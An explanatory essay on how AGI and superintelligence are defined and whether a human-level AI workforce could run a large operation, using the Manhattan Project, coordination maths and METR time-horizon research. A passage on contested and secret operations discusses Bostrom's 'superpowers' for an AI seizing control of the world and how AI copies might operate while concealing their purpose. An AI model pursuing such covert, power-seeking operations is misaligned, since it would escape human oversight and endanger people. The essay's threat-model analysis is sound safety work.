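# From AGI to Superintelligence: How Wide the Gap Is, and Whether an AGI Could Run a Large Operation

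## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, such as programming or drafting a contract. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than humans across virtually all of those tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for either. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

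One question about the gap between AGI and superintelligence is whether an AI of roughly human ability could organise a large operation, one that needs many workers, many dependent steps and months or years of sustained direction, or whether only a superintelligence could. Another is how long the move from AGI to superintelligence would take. The answer to each affects how much the other matters. If AGI is enough for large operations, a ten-year gap before superintelligence gives people little protection, because from the start of that decade AI can already do much of what they worried superintelligence would do. If large operations need superintelligence, people can use those ten years to prepare, and it matters a great deal whether the gap is actually ten years or ten months.

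### Agents, copies, effective compute and takeoff

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. An AI agent is a model that acts in steps towards a goal, using tools and reacting to results. For example, an agent fixing a software bug opens the files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

A copy is one running instance of a model, and a company with enough computers can run many at once. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, point out that copying can preserve an AI's memory state as well as its code. An operator could therefore duplicate a worker together with everything it has learned on the job, halt it for a month, and resume it where it stopped. Copies of one model can also share what they learn as numerical updates, which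 people have no way of doing. (Whether a crowd of copies can work as an organisation is a separate matter.)

The number of copies a company can run depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each unit. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so each copy running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people. They offer this as a hypothetical. Investment may not keep growing so fast, and more advanced AIs may each need much more computing, but a million copies of a capable system is still a plausible premise.

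Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from about human level to far above it. One reason to expect a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra traces the classic definition of takeoff speed, the time from AGI to superintelligence, to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. She calls the terms AGI and superintelligence "very slippery". "The gap" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a difference in ability or the time needed to close it.

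### Comparing an AI with individual people

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scheme called "Levels of AGI" that several later authors build on. It rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. Generality is either narrow or general. An Emerging system equals or somewhat beats an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms every human. Morris and colleagues call a general system at the Competent level "Competent AGI", which they think best fits most older uses of "AGI". A general Superhuman system is ASI.

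The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system at the median in programming could therefore do a programmer's job. If the percentiles covered all adults, a median system would be useless as a programmer, because the median adult cannot write software.

To earn a level, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it. A system with the required abilities counts as AGI even if it is not deployed. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count or what share of them makes up "most", though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%.

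Critics have objected to these gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses frameworks for settling claims about AGI, argues that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the binary treatment of generality and propose five degrees of it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that "human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Percentiles partly answer this objection by specifying a population for each task, but that population changes with the task. The median of a small, highly selected profession is a much higher bar than the median of everyone who can write an essay, so reaching the median is a quite different achievement in each case.

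The forecasting group AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. In a thought experiment, an AI qualifies if, placed in the present day with no human coders and 5% of the company's computing power, it would keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without AI. The group later described the milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. A reader of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) asked how anyone would know when that point had been reached, which is a fair question because no company is likely to face that exact choice. The group first estimated the milestone's date from AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in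 skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It now concedes that the time horizon matching the milestone is unclear, and that perhaps no finite one would do.

Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can automate all of AI research and development. Besides coding, this takes research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Despite the name, the system need only match the company's best human researcher in taste, within 1% of the company's computing power. The Superintelligent AI Researcher goes well beyond that person, and here the definition is mathematical. Let *s* be a researcher's distance above the median, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread on a bell curve). The milestone requires

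*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)].

The median is zero, so the AI must be three times as far above it as the best human is. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, the AI must be nine above, a level that about one person in 10<sup>19</sup> would reach. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the group imagines sampling researchers from parallel Earths.

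The remaining milestones concern general ability. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. An AI with expert ability that needs too much computing power to run in large numbers would therefore not qualify. ASI is as general as TED-AI, but twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The "median professional" is also hypothetical, defined as the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. This definition avoids a weakness in Morris and colleagues'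 percentiles, which depend on how selective each profession is.

### Comparing an AI with organisations

Genewein and colleagues set a lower threshold for AGI and an apparently much higher one for ASI. Their AGI is a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Competent AGI. Their ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They illustrate this with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

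The definition includes a date because people perform better with better tools, so the human standard would otherwise rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, a human team could build an ASI, give it the task and claim the result. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", which counts a system as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because the bar might be much higher and partly because people would still have to steer such a system towards outputs they want.

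Genewein and colleagues place an AI that equals human experts in every area, without surpassing them, between AGI and ASI, and allow that it is arguably already a form of superintelligence. When the AI Futures Project plots its forecasts for "AGI", it means TED-AI, which is much the same system and therefore well beyond what Genewein and colleagues call AGI.

Whether only a superintelligence could run a large operation depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. If it means outperforming an organisation of tens of thousands of people, then an AI workforce that merely equals such an organisation is already near the threshold, and the claim is almost true by definition. It is not entirely so, because a superintelligence must outperform the organisation in virtually every domain, and a single operation covers only some. If superintelligence instead means far exceeding the best individual,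 the claim is empirical and could be false. OpenAI's five-step ladder, which Fortune (2024) contrasted with DeepMind's levels, includes a step for AI that does the "work of an organization". That step describes what the AI gets done but doesn't specify how intelligent each copy must be.

Bostrom's older vocabulary distinguishes three ways in which a system can exceed people. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works at a far higher speed. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.

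Speeding up a mind has different effects from adding more minds. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* use the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. Adding people helps when a task can be split into parts, but those working on them then have to communicate. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even though each is directly good at different tasks. This eventual equivalence does not make a large group of ordinary minds equal to one extraordinary mind when the group starts work.

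### Three test cases

We can imagine three systems. The first has median ability at everything. The second is a million copies of the first. The third is superhuman at mathematics, poor at physical work, and about as good as a median professional at other cognitive work.

| Definition | Median at everything | A million copies of it | Superhuman at mathematics, poor at physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
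| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI if "median" refers to skilled adults, otherwise Emerging AGI | No rule for scoring a group | Competent AGI, with one Superhuman skill |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | ASI only if the group outdoes tens of thousands of experts almost everywhere | AGI |
| AI Futures Project | Below TED-AI | Below TED-AI, possibly an Automated Coder | Below TED-AI |
| Bostrom | No form of superintelligence | Collective superintelligence, if the group vastly outstrips existing ones | No form of superintelligence |

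Authors disagree about whether the median system is AGI. It qualifies for Genewein and colleagues but not under OpenAI's charter, which reserves the term for systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work"; Morris and colleagues put that threshold at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) allows both readings, with a "weak" AGI at average human level and a "full" AGI at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. Whether the median system meets the TED-AI milestone is less clear than the table suggests. The milestone's one-line definition requires top experts' ability, but its test requires only the automation of 95% of remote jobs, and a system that matches the median professional in every occupation could arguably automate most jobs as people ordinarily do them. "Median" also understates the system's ability compared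 with individual skilled workers, since nobody is at once a median tax lawyer, a median actuary and a median Finnish translator.

Whether a million copies of an AGI amount to an ASI may depend on the task. If we take Genewein and colleagues' "tens of thousands" of experts as 30,000, their ten years of work is 300,000 years of labour, and an ASI should need about one year to do the same work. A million copies at human speed put in a million years of labour in that year, more than three times as much, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. But median work may not add up to expert work. It plausibly does for some jobs, such as checking a vast archive, but it may never do so for a proof that needs one very good idea, in which case the million copies remain a very large AGI.

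It is also unclear whether "any current cognitive system", in Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, includes organisations. Several companies and armies already have more than a million members. If they count, a million median copies would have to be much better organised or much faster to vastly outstrip them. Having more copies does not help meet the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, which uses the quality of the best individual's work as the comparison. It could help reach the Automated Coder milestone, which concerns the output of a whole coding staff.

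The mathematician is close to a real case, since Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among the results that frontier AI has already produced. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. On their definition and on Morris and colleagues', whether a system that is brilliant at mathematics is general depends on its other abilities. Weakness at physical work doesn't count against the system under Morris and colleagues' scheme or the AI Futures Project's, which concerns remote jobs. It would count against it for the psychologist Gary Marcus, because one of his proposed tests of AGI is to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. It is also not always clear which tasks are "cognitive". Another reader of *Q1 2026 timelines update* asked whether TED-AI would have to match an expert mechanical engineer at designing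 an assembly of hundreds of moving parts, which is desk work but depends on spatial judgement.

### How the choice of definition lengthens the gap

The length of takeoff is the time between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, so it depends on how both terms are defined. Setting a lower bar for AGI makes the first date earlier, and setting a higher bar for superintelligence makes the second date later. Either change lengthens takeoff, even if beliefs about how AI will progress stay the same.

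Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will match the median professional at most cognitive tasks in year 0, match top experts at virtually all of them in year 3, meet the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI in year 4, and outdo tens of thousands of coordinated experts in year 6. If one forecaster uses TED-AI as the meaning of AGI and the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, they will report a takeoff of one year. If the other uses Genewein and colleagues' definitions of both terms, they will report six years. The two could seem to disagree about how fast takeoff will be, even though they expect the same events at the same times.

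The definitions of AGI and superintelligence may not equally affect the time between them. If progress speeds up, early gains in ability take longer than later gains of the same size, so lowering the bar for AGI adds more time than raising the bar for superintelligence by the same amount. If progress slows down, raising the bar for superintelligence adds more.

Cotra thinks this distortion affects the actual debate, because people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind, which exaggerates their estimates of how long the subsequent takeoff will last. The AI Futures Project often measures takeoff from the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher. Those milestones concern AI research rather than general ability, so durations measured from them are not comparable with durations measured from a median-level AGI.

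The gap between AGI and superintelligence can also look longer when an ability is confused with its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when large social change begins. Measuring from the date a laboratory first has AGI to the date superintelligence has visibly changed the economy includes the time the technology takes to spread as well as the time it takes to improve. The study also reports that experts' forecasts depend strongly on wording. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The study attributes the later date partly to the need for deployment. Some of the 69-year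 difference probably comes from the phrasing alone, because the AI Futures Project gives the second question's wording as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", and a machine that outperformed people at every task would seem to make them so.

To avoid arguments over labels, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by events outside the AI companies. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Two people who give different answers disagree about the world, not just about terms. But progress in batteries also depends on factories and experiments, so a slow result could mean either that AI was improving slowly or that a very capable AI was held back by a lack of equipment.

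For the question about large operations, the important date is when an AI first becomes able to run one. Changing the definition of AGI or superintelligence does not change that date, only whether it falls before AGI, between AGI and superintelligence, or when superintelligence arrives.

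## What running a large operation requires

Running a large operation takes several abilities, and an AI could have some of them without the rest. Take a company that wants to build and open a hospital within four years. The people in charge have to:

- set a strategy, which means deciding what kind of hospital to build, where, and whether to convert an old building or start from bare ground;
- divide the work into tasks that depend on one another, so that the foundations come before the walls and the nurses start a few weeks before the first patients rather than a year before;
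- assign each task to someone able to do it, and check the result;
- keep information consistent, so that when the architects move an operating theatre the electricians stop working from the old drawing;
- revise the plan after surprises, such as a bankrupt supplier or a buried stream;
- deal with people, including those who are frightened, offended or holding out for more money;
- obtain money, equipment and legal standing.

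Obtaining money and legal standing depends more on other people's permission than the other requirements do. A director can sign a building contract because the law treats the hospital company as a body that can owe money and be sued for it. An AI with the same judgement but no bank account, and nobody willing to sign on its behalf, could write the plan but not carry it out. Many organisations have the opposite problem, with money, land and lawyers but no workable plan.

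*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines two properties that cover part of the list. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives and then carries them out, as a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough to qualify a language model, since it may not have chosen the text to advance any objective. A planner has "strategic awareness" if its models also represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could.

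Whoever leads a large operation needs more than agentic planning and strategic awareness, though both are necessary. MuZero, a program that learns to play board and video games by planning ahead, counts as an agentic planner on Carlsmith's definition, but it could not run a hospital. Strategic awareness comes closer, because a leader has to understand what a bigger budget or a minister's support would make possible. Neither property covers checking a subcontractor's work or keeping the drawings up to date. Neither includes the means to act, since Carlsmith counts a system as a planner even if all it can do is answer questions. He also allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans on its own. A workforce could therefore have every ability on the list even if no single member did.

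### Why coordination costs grow

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten workers have 45 possible channels between them and 1,000 workers have 499,500, so multiplying the staff by 100 multiplies the channels by 11,100.

Suppose each worker spends 1% of their time coordinating with each colleague. A team of *n* then does as much useful work as *n*[1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)] people who don't have to coordinate. That comes to 9.1 for a team of ten and 25.5 for a team of fifty, which is about the maximum. A team of a hundred does the work of one person, because each member spends 99% of their time coordinating.

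Organisations use hierarchy to limit the number of communication channels. If everyone except the head has one manager, 1,000 people need only 999 reporting lines. The number of people who report directly to one manager is the span of control. With a span of ten, a head and five layers below hold 111,111 people. A span of twenty fits 168,421 people into a head and four layers, but each manager has half as much time for each subordinate. Narrower spans allow closer supervision but require more layers, and each layer can delay or soften bad news. A hierarchy also removes channels that people sometimes need. For example, two engineers whose parts have to fit together may have no common boss below the top.

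Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. The newcomers don't know the project, so the existing team has to stop and teach them. Managers have to divide up the remaining work again, and more people have to keep each other informed. The rule applies much less to work that divides easily into separate tasks, such as a late harvest, where extra pickers help almost at once.

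Even if communication cost nothing, some work would still have to happen in order. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that this limits machines with many processors, and the formula that now bears his name works equally well for people. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest equally, then

speedup = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*].

When *s* is 10%, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers 9.2 times and 1,000 workers 9.9 times. Adding workers can never give more than a tenfold speedup. A larger speedup requires doing the sequential steps faster or finding a way not to wait for them.

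Delegation also creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. Whoever delegates a task (the principal) cannot see everything that the person doing it (the agent) knows or does, and the two want different things. For example, a builder on a fixed fee gains by using cheaper concrete. The hospital company can inspect the work, pay by results or choose a builder with a reputation to lose, but all of these cost money, and the inspectors need checking too. In a tall hierarchy, the problem recurs at every layer because each middle manager is an agent to the person above and a principal to those below.

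### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is one of the best-documented large operations. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to work out its size. Employment rose from almost nothing to a peak of 125,310 in 22 months. Because people kept leaving, the project had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them joined before the bombs were dropped in August 1945.

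Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, averaged 20% a month. If every worker had been equally likely to leave, 7% of a crew would have remained after a year. Three people resigned for every one dismissed, and most dismissals were for chronic absenteeism. The project evidently did not depend on its labourers having long memories of the work or being devoted to the cause.

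At its peak, the Manhattan Project's workforce contained about 7.9 billion possible pairs of people. A steep hierarchy meant that most of those pairs never had to deal with each other. A small group of senior officials kept authority over broad policy. Below them was a Military Policy Committee. A wartime report in the National Security Archive lists its members as the science administrator Vannevar Bush, with James Conant as his alternate, an admiral and two generals. One of the generals, Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, had executive charge of the work. He oversaw the contractors, such as the chemical company DuPont at Hanford, and Los Alamos, a laboratory of at most a couple of thousand people where Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs. The Apollo programme relied on contractors even more heavily. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to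 the Moon* gives a peak workforce of 390,000 in industry, 33,000 in NASA's own centres and 10,000 in universities.

Several decisions that set the Manhattan Project's course depended on very few people. Its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a production site in Tennessee for further study, though the scientists pressed him to go ahead. Leslie Groves took over on 17 September 1942 and acted to obtain the site within two days, according to OSTI's *Groves and the MED (1942)*, a US Department of Energy history. He also secured the top priority rating for scarce materials. According to a history from Y-12, the plant on the Tennessee site, Groves drafted the letter himself and got Donald Nelson, who ran American war production, to sign it by bluffing that he would go to President Roosevelt if Nelson refused.

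Groves had wider authority than Marshall, so the difference was not all due to his character. OSTI adds that Marshall, who stayed on as district engineer, later proved useful because he was cautious.

Groves could not plan in the ordinary way. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew how much uranium or plutonium each bomb would need. They thought their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, so if they said 100 pounds, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to cook for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests.

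He and his colleagues responded by pursuing several methods at once and starting to build plants before the scientists had finished the research. In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee, on Groves's and Conant's advice, cancelled one method of separating uranium and took three other production methods to full scale without pilot plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In Amdahl's terms, they were shrinking the part of the job that had to happen in sequence. This approach cost a great deal of money and risked building plants that would turn out to be useless.

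By mid-1944, none of the project's plants was enriching uranium well enough. Los Alamos had also found that reactor-made plutonium underwent spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples, so a plutonium "gun" bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, would fizzle before the pieces met. The project therefore had no workable design for a plutonium bomb, and it lacked the enriched uranium to use in a gun bomb.

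Groves and Oppenheimer reorganised the work. They revived thermal diffusion, a separation process that the project had discarded but that the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing independently for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 duplicates of the Navy's experimental plant. They also linked the previously rival separation processes so that one plant's output fed the next. Within two weeks Oppenheimer also redirected Los Alamos towards implosion, a design that uses explosives to crush a plutonium core, which a small group had been studying as a backup. The implosion bomb worked in its first test, in July 1945.

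The leaders could not have made these decisions alone. Other people had measured the plutonium, developed thermal diffusion and spent a year on implosion when it looked like a second-best option. Groves and Oppenheimer had to recognise which option would rescue the project, and they had the authority to move thousands of people and large sums of money as soon as they chose.

### The argument from human organisations

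The fact that humans run large operations does not by itself show that a human-level AI could. Organisations run them, usually under unusual leaders, whereas "human-level" may mean the ability of one median person. A randomly chosen adult in Groves's job would very probably have failed. Carlsmith makes a related point about power, that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology rather than unaided individuals.

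*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) gives a rough idea of how unusual leaders are. It matched Swedish military tests, which nearly all men took at about 18, with the later careers of 1.3 million men, including 26,000 chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a weighted combination of cognitive ability, height and non-cognitive ability (traits such as persistence and emotional stability).

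That is well above the median but not rare. More than a hundred times as many men in managerial jobs had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief but did not get such a post during the seven years of the study. Perhaps many of them could have done the job but there were too few posts. Or perhaps the job requires something that tests at 18 don't measure, such as judgement built over decades. The data fit either explanation. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top, which concerns getting the job rather than doing it well. They also found that non-cognitive ability was the best predictor of becoming a chief executive. This matters for AI because the usual definitions of AGI count cognitive tasks, and it isn't obvious whether calming an angry contractor is one.

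A defender of the argument can reply that an AGI need only be able to fill each role in the organisation, including the leader's, because its operator can run a copy for each rather than put one median person in charge of everything. Whether it can fill the leader's role depends on whose median it matches. An AGI at the median of skilled adults could do the work of a median chief executive. But Genewein and colleagues also describe AGI more loosely, as roughly matching the median individual performance of today's humans. An AGI of that kind might fill most of the jobs on the site and still be unable to lead it.

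The reply also works only if AGI can fill every role, while definitions of AGI require only competence at most cognitive tasks. A hospital with no anaesthetists cannot perform major surgery, however good the rest of its staff. An AI could likewise qualify as AGI yet lack an ability on which the whole operation depends. People could fill the missing roles, but they would be harder to recruit for an operation that most people would refuse to join than for a hospital. So few people have ever held a job like Groves's that there is barely a median human performance for an AGI to match. Even with every role filled, the copies would have to work together and carry a plan through many steps without losing track of it.

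Still, running a large operation does not require superintelligence, since humans ran the Manhattan Project. An AI workforce could do what the project's people did if it matched them role by role, coordinated as well as they did and had the same backing. It would need robots or hired labour for the large amount of construction, and a government to supply land, materials and about $2 billion in the money of the time.

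### Operations that people resist or that must stay secret

The ability needed to run a large operation depends largely on the task when people cooperate, but it also depends on how able the opponents are when the operation is contested. The people who worked for the Manhattan Project mostly wanted it to succeed, or at least wanted to be paid, and its hardest problems, such as separating uranium isotopes, were technical ones that did not change in response to its efforts. A hospital's planners can show their schedule to everyone involved, and a supplier who spots a mistake will probably tell them. Human opponents adapt, so the planner of a military campaign has to assume that somebody is looking for mistakes to exploit.

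Bostrom's concept of strategising ability applies to the contested case. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, he lists it among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, and describes it as useful for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. The others are amplifying its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. That standard is reasonable for an AI opposed by the whole world, but far higher than an AI would need to meet to build a hospital.

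Carlsmith sets a lower standard, which he calls "advanced capability". The system must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as military strategy, scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It does not have to be a superintelligence, or even an AGI. Even this is more than many operations require. Groves did not have to be the best strategist in the world to build the bomb, because the people who controlled the land and the materials were on his side.

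In a contested operation, even a large advantage in intelligence may not be enough. *Superintelligence 8* cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth had no comparable effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

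Secrecy makes an operation harder in other ways. It forced the Manhattan Project to use remote sites and to get labour and supplies by deception, and it irritated the scientists. According to Atomic Archive, many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Workers who don't know the purpose of their task are also less likely to notice when something is wrong with it. But secrecy also helped Groves by freeing him from normal peacetime politics, and he knew the money would keep coming as long as the White House backed him.

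A government helped keep this operation secret, so we can learn little from it about operations that have to stay hidden from the government. Their organisers cannot sue a supplier who cheats them, borrow openly from a bank, or credibly threaten to call the president. Anyone they recruit might report them. An AI that used its own copies as staff would need fewer recruits, but it would still have to get computers and electricity from somebody without revealing what they were for.

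## Carrying a plan through many steps

Opening a hospital takes thousands of dependent steps, and each must either go right or be fixed in time. One reason to doubt that a human-level AI could manage this is that small error rates compound. Suppose an AI completes each step correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and nobody fixes them. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, the AI completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

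The same formula also supports a more hopeful conclusion. If the whole plan has to succeed with probability *s*, the longest plan the AI can manage is

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

With *s* at 50%, an AI that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693, and at 99.99% it can manage 6,931. The last improvement is only 0.09 of a percentage point, so it would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the AI manage a plan ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that short tests can make AI progress seem to be slowing when the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially.

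Both conclusions assume that the error rate stays constant and that errors can't be corrected. They also assume that we know what counts as a step. Ordering the steel for a hospital could be one step or forty, and *p* would differ accordingly. Measuring a task's length in human working time avoids the need to define a step.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the task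 length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success declines with length. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then

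success rate = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>.

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High success rates require tasks much shorter than *h*: about 0.32*h* for 80%, 0.15*h* for 90% and 0.014*h* for 99%.

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study that introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times. METR's own curve has the form 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>], where β sets how steeply success declines. A β of 0.86 gives a fivefold gap. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two curves have quite different implications:

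| | Half-life model | METR's form of curve, with a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| Longest task at 90% success | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 12% |

Compared with the alternative, METR's form of curve predicts shorter task horizons at near-perfect reliability and much longer ones at a one-in-eight success rate. These predictions are extrapolations. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result.

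By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his newer view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that gets through the first few hours of a project without failing is more likely to get through the next few. But Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish the decline, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones.

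An agent's failure rate can seem to decline over time, even if it is constant within each task, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls from 100% at the start to 72% on one-hour tasks, a drop of 28%. Between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, it falls only from 25% to 23%, a relative drop of about 7%, because nearly all the successes at those lengths come from the easier kind of task.

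METR's data contain such a mix. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for a large operation because the operator can rerun an agent that fails at random, but needs a person or a different AI for tasks the agent always fails.

In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. The largest part of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists the model had to consult. The error rate therefore depends partly on how much material an agent handles at once, which is a reason to divide a plan into smaller pieces.

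People's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly. Ord points out that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. His formula would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (He gives 6.25% because he halved the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Perhaps people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or perhaps the data combine strong testers with weak ones. Either way, skilled professionals had a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes on METR's tasks, and people like them run large operations. A short horizon therefore doesn't by itself show that AI can't run one.

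### Following a plan that is already known

An AI can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second problem with a task that required no outside knowledge or decisions. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

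Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each individual step.

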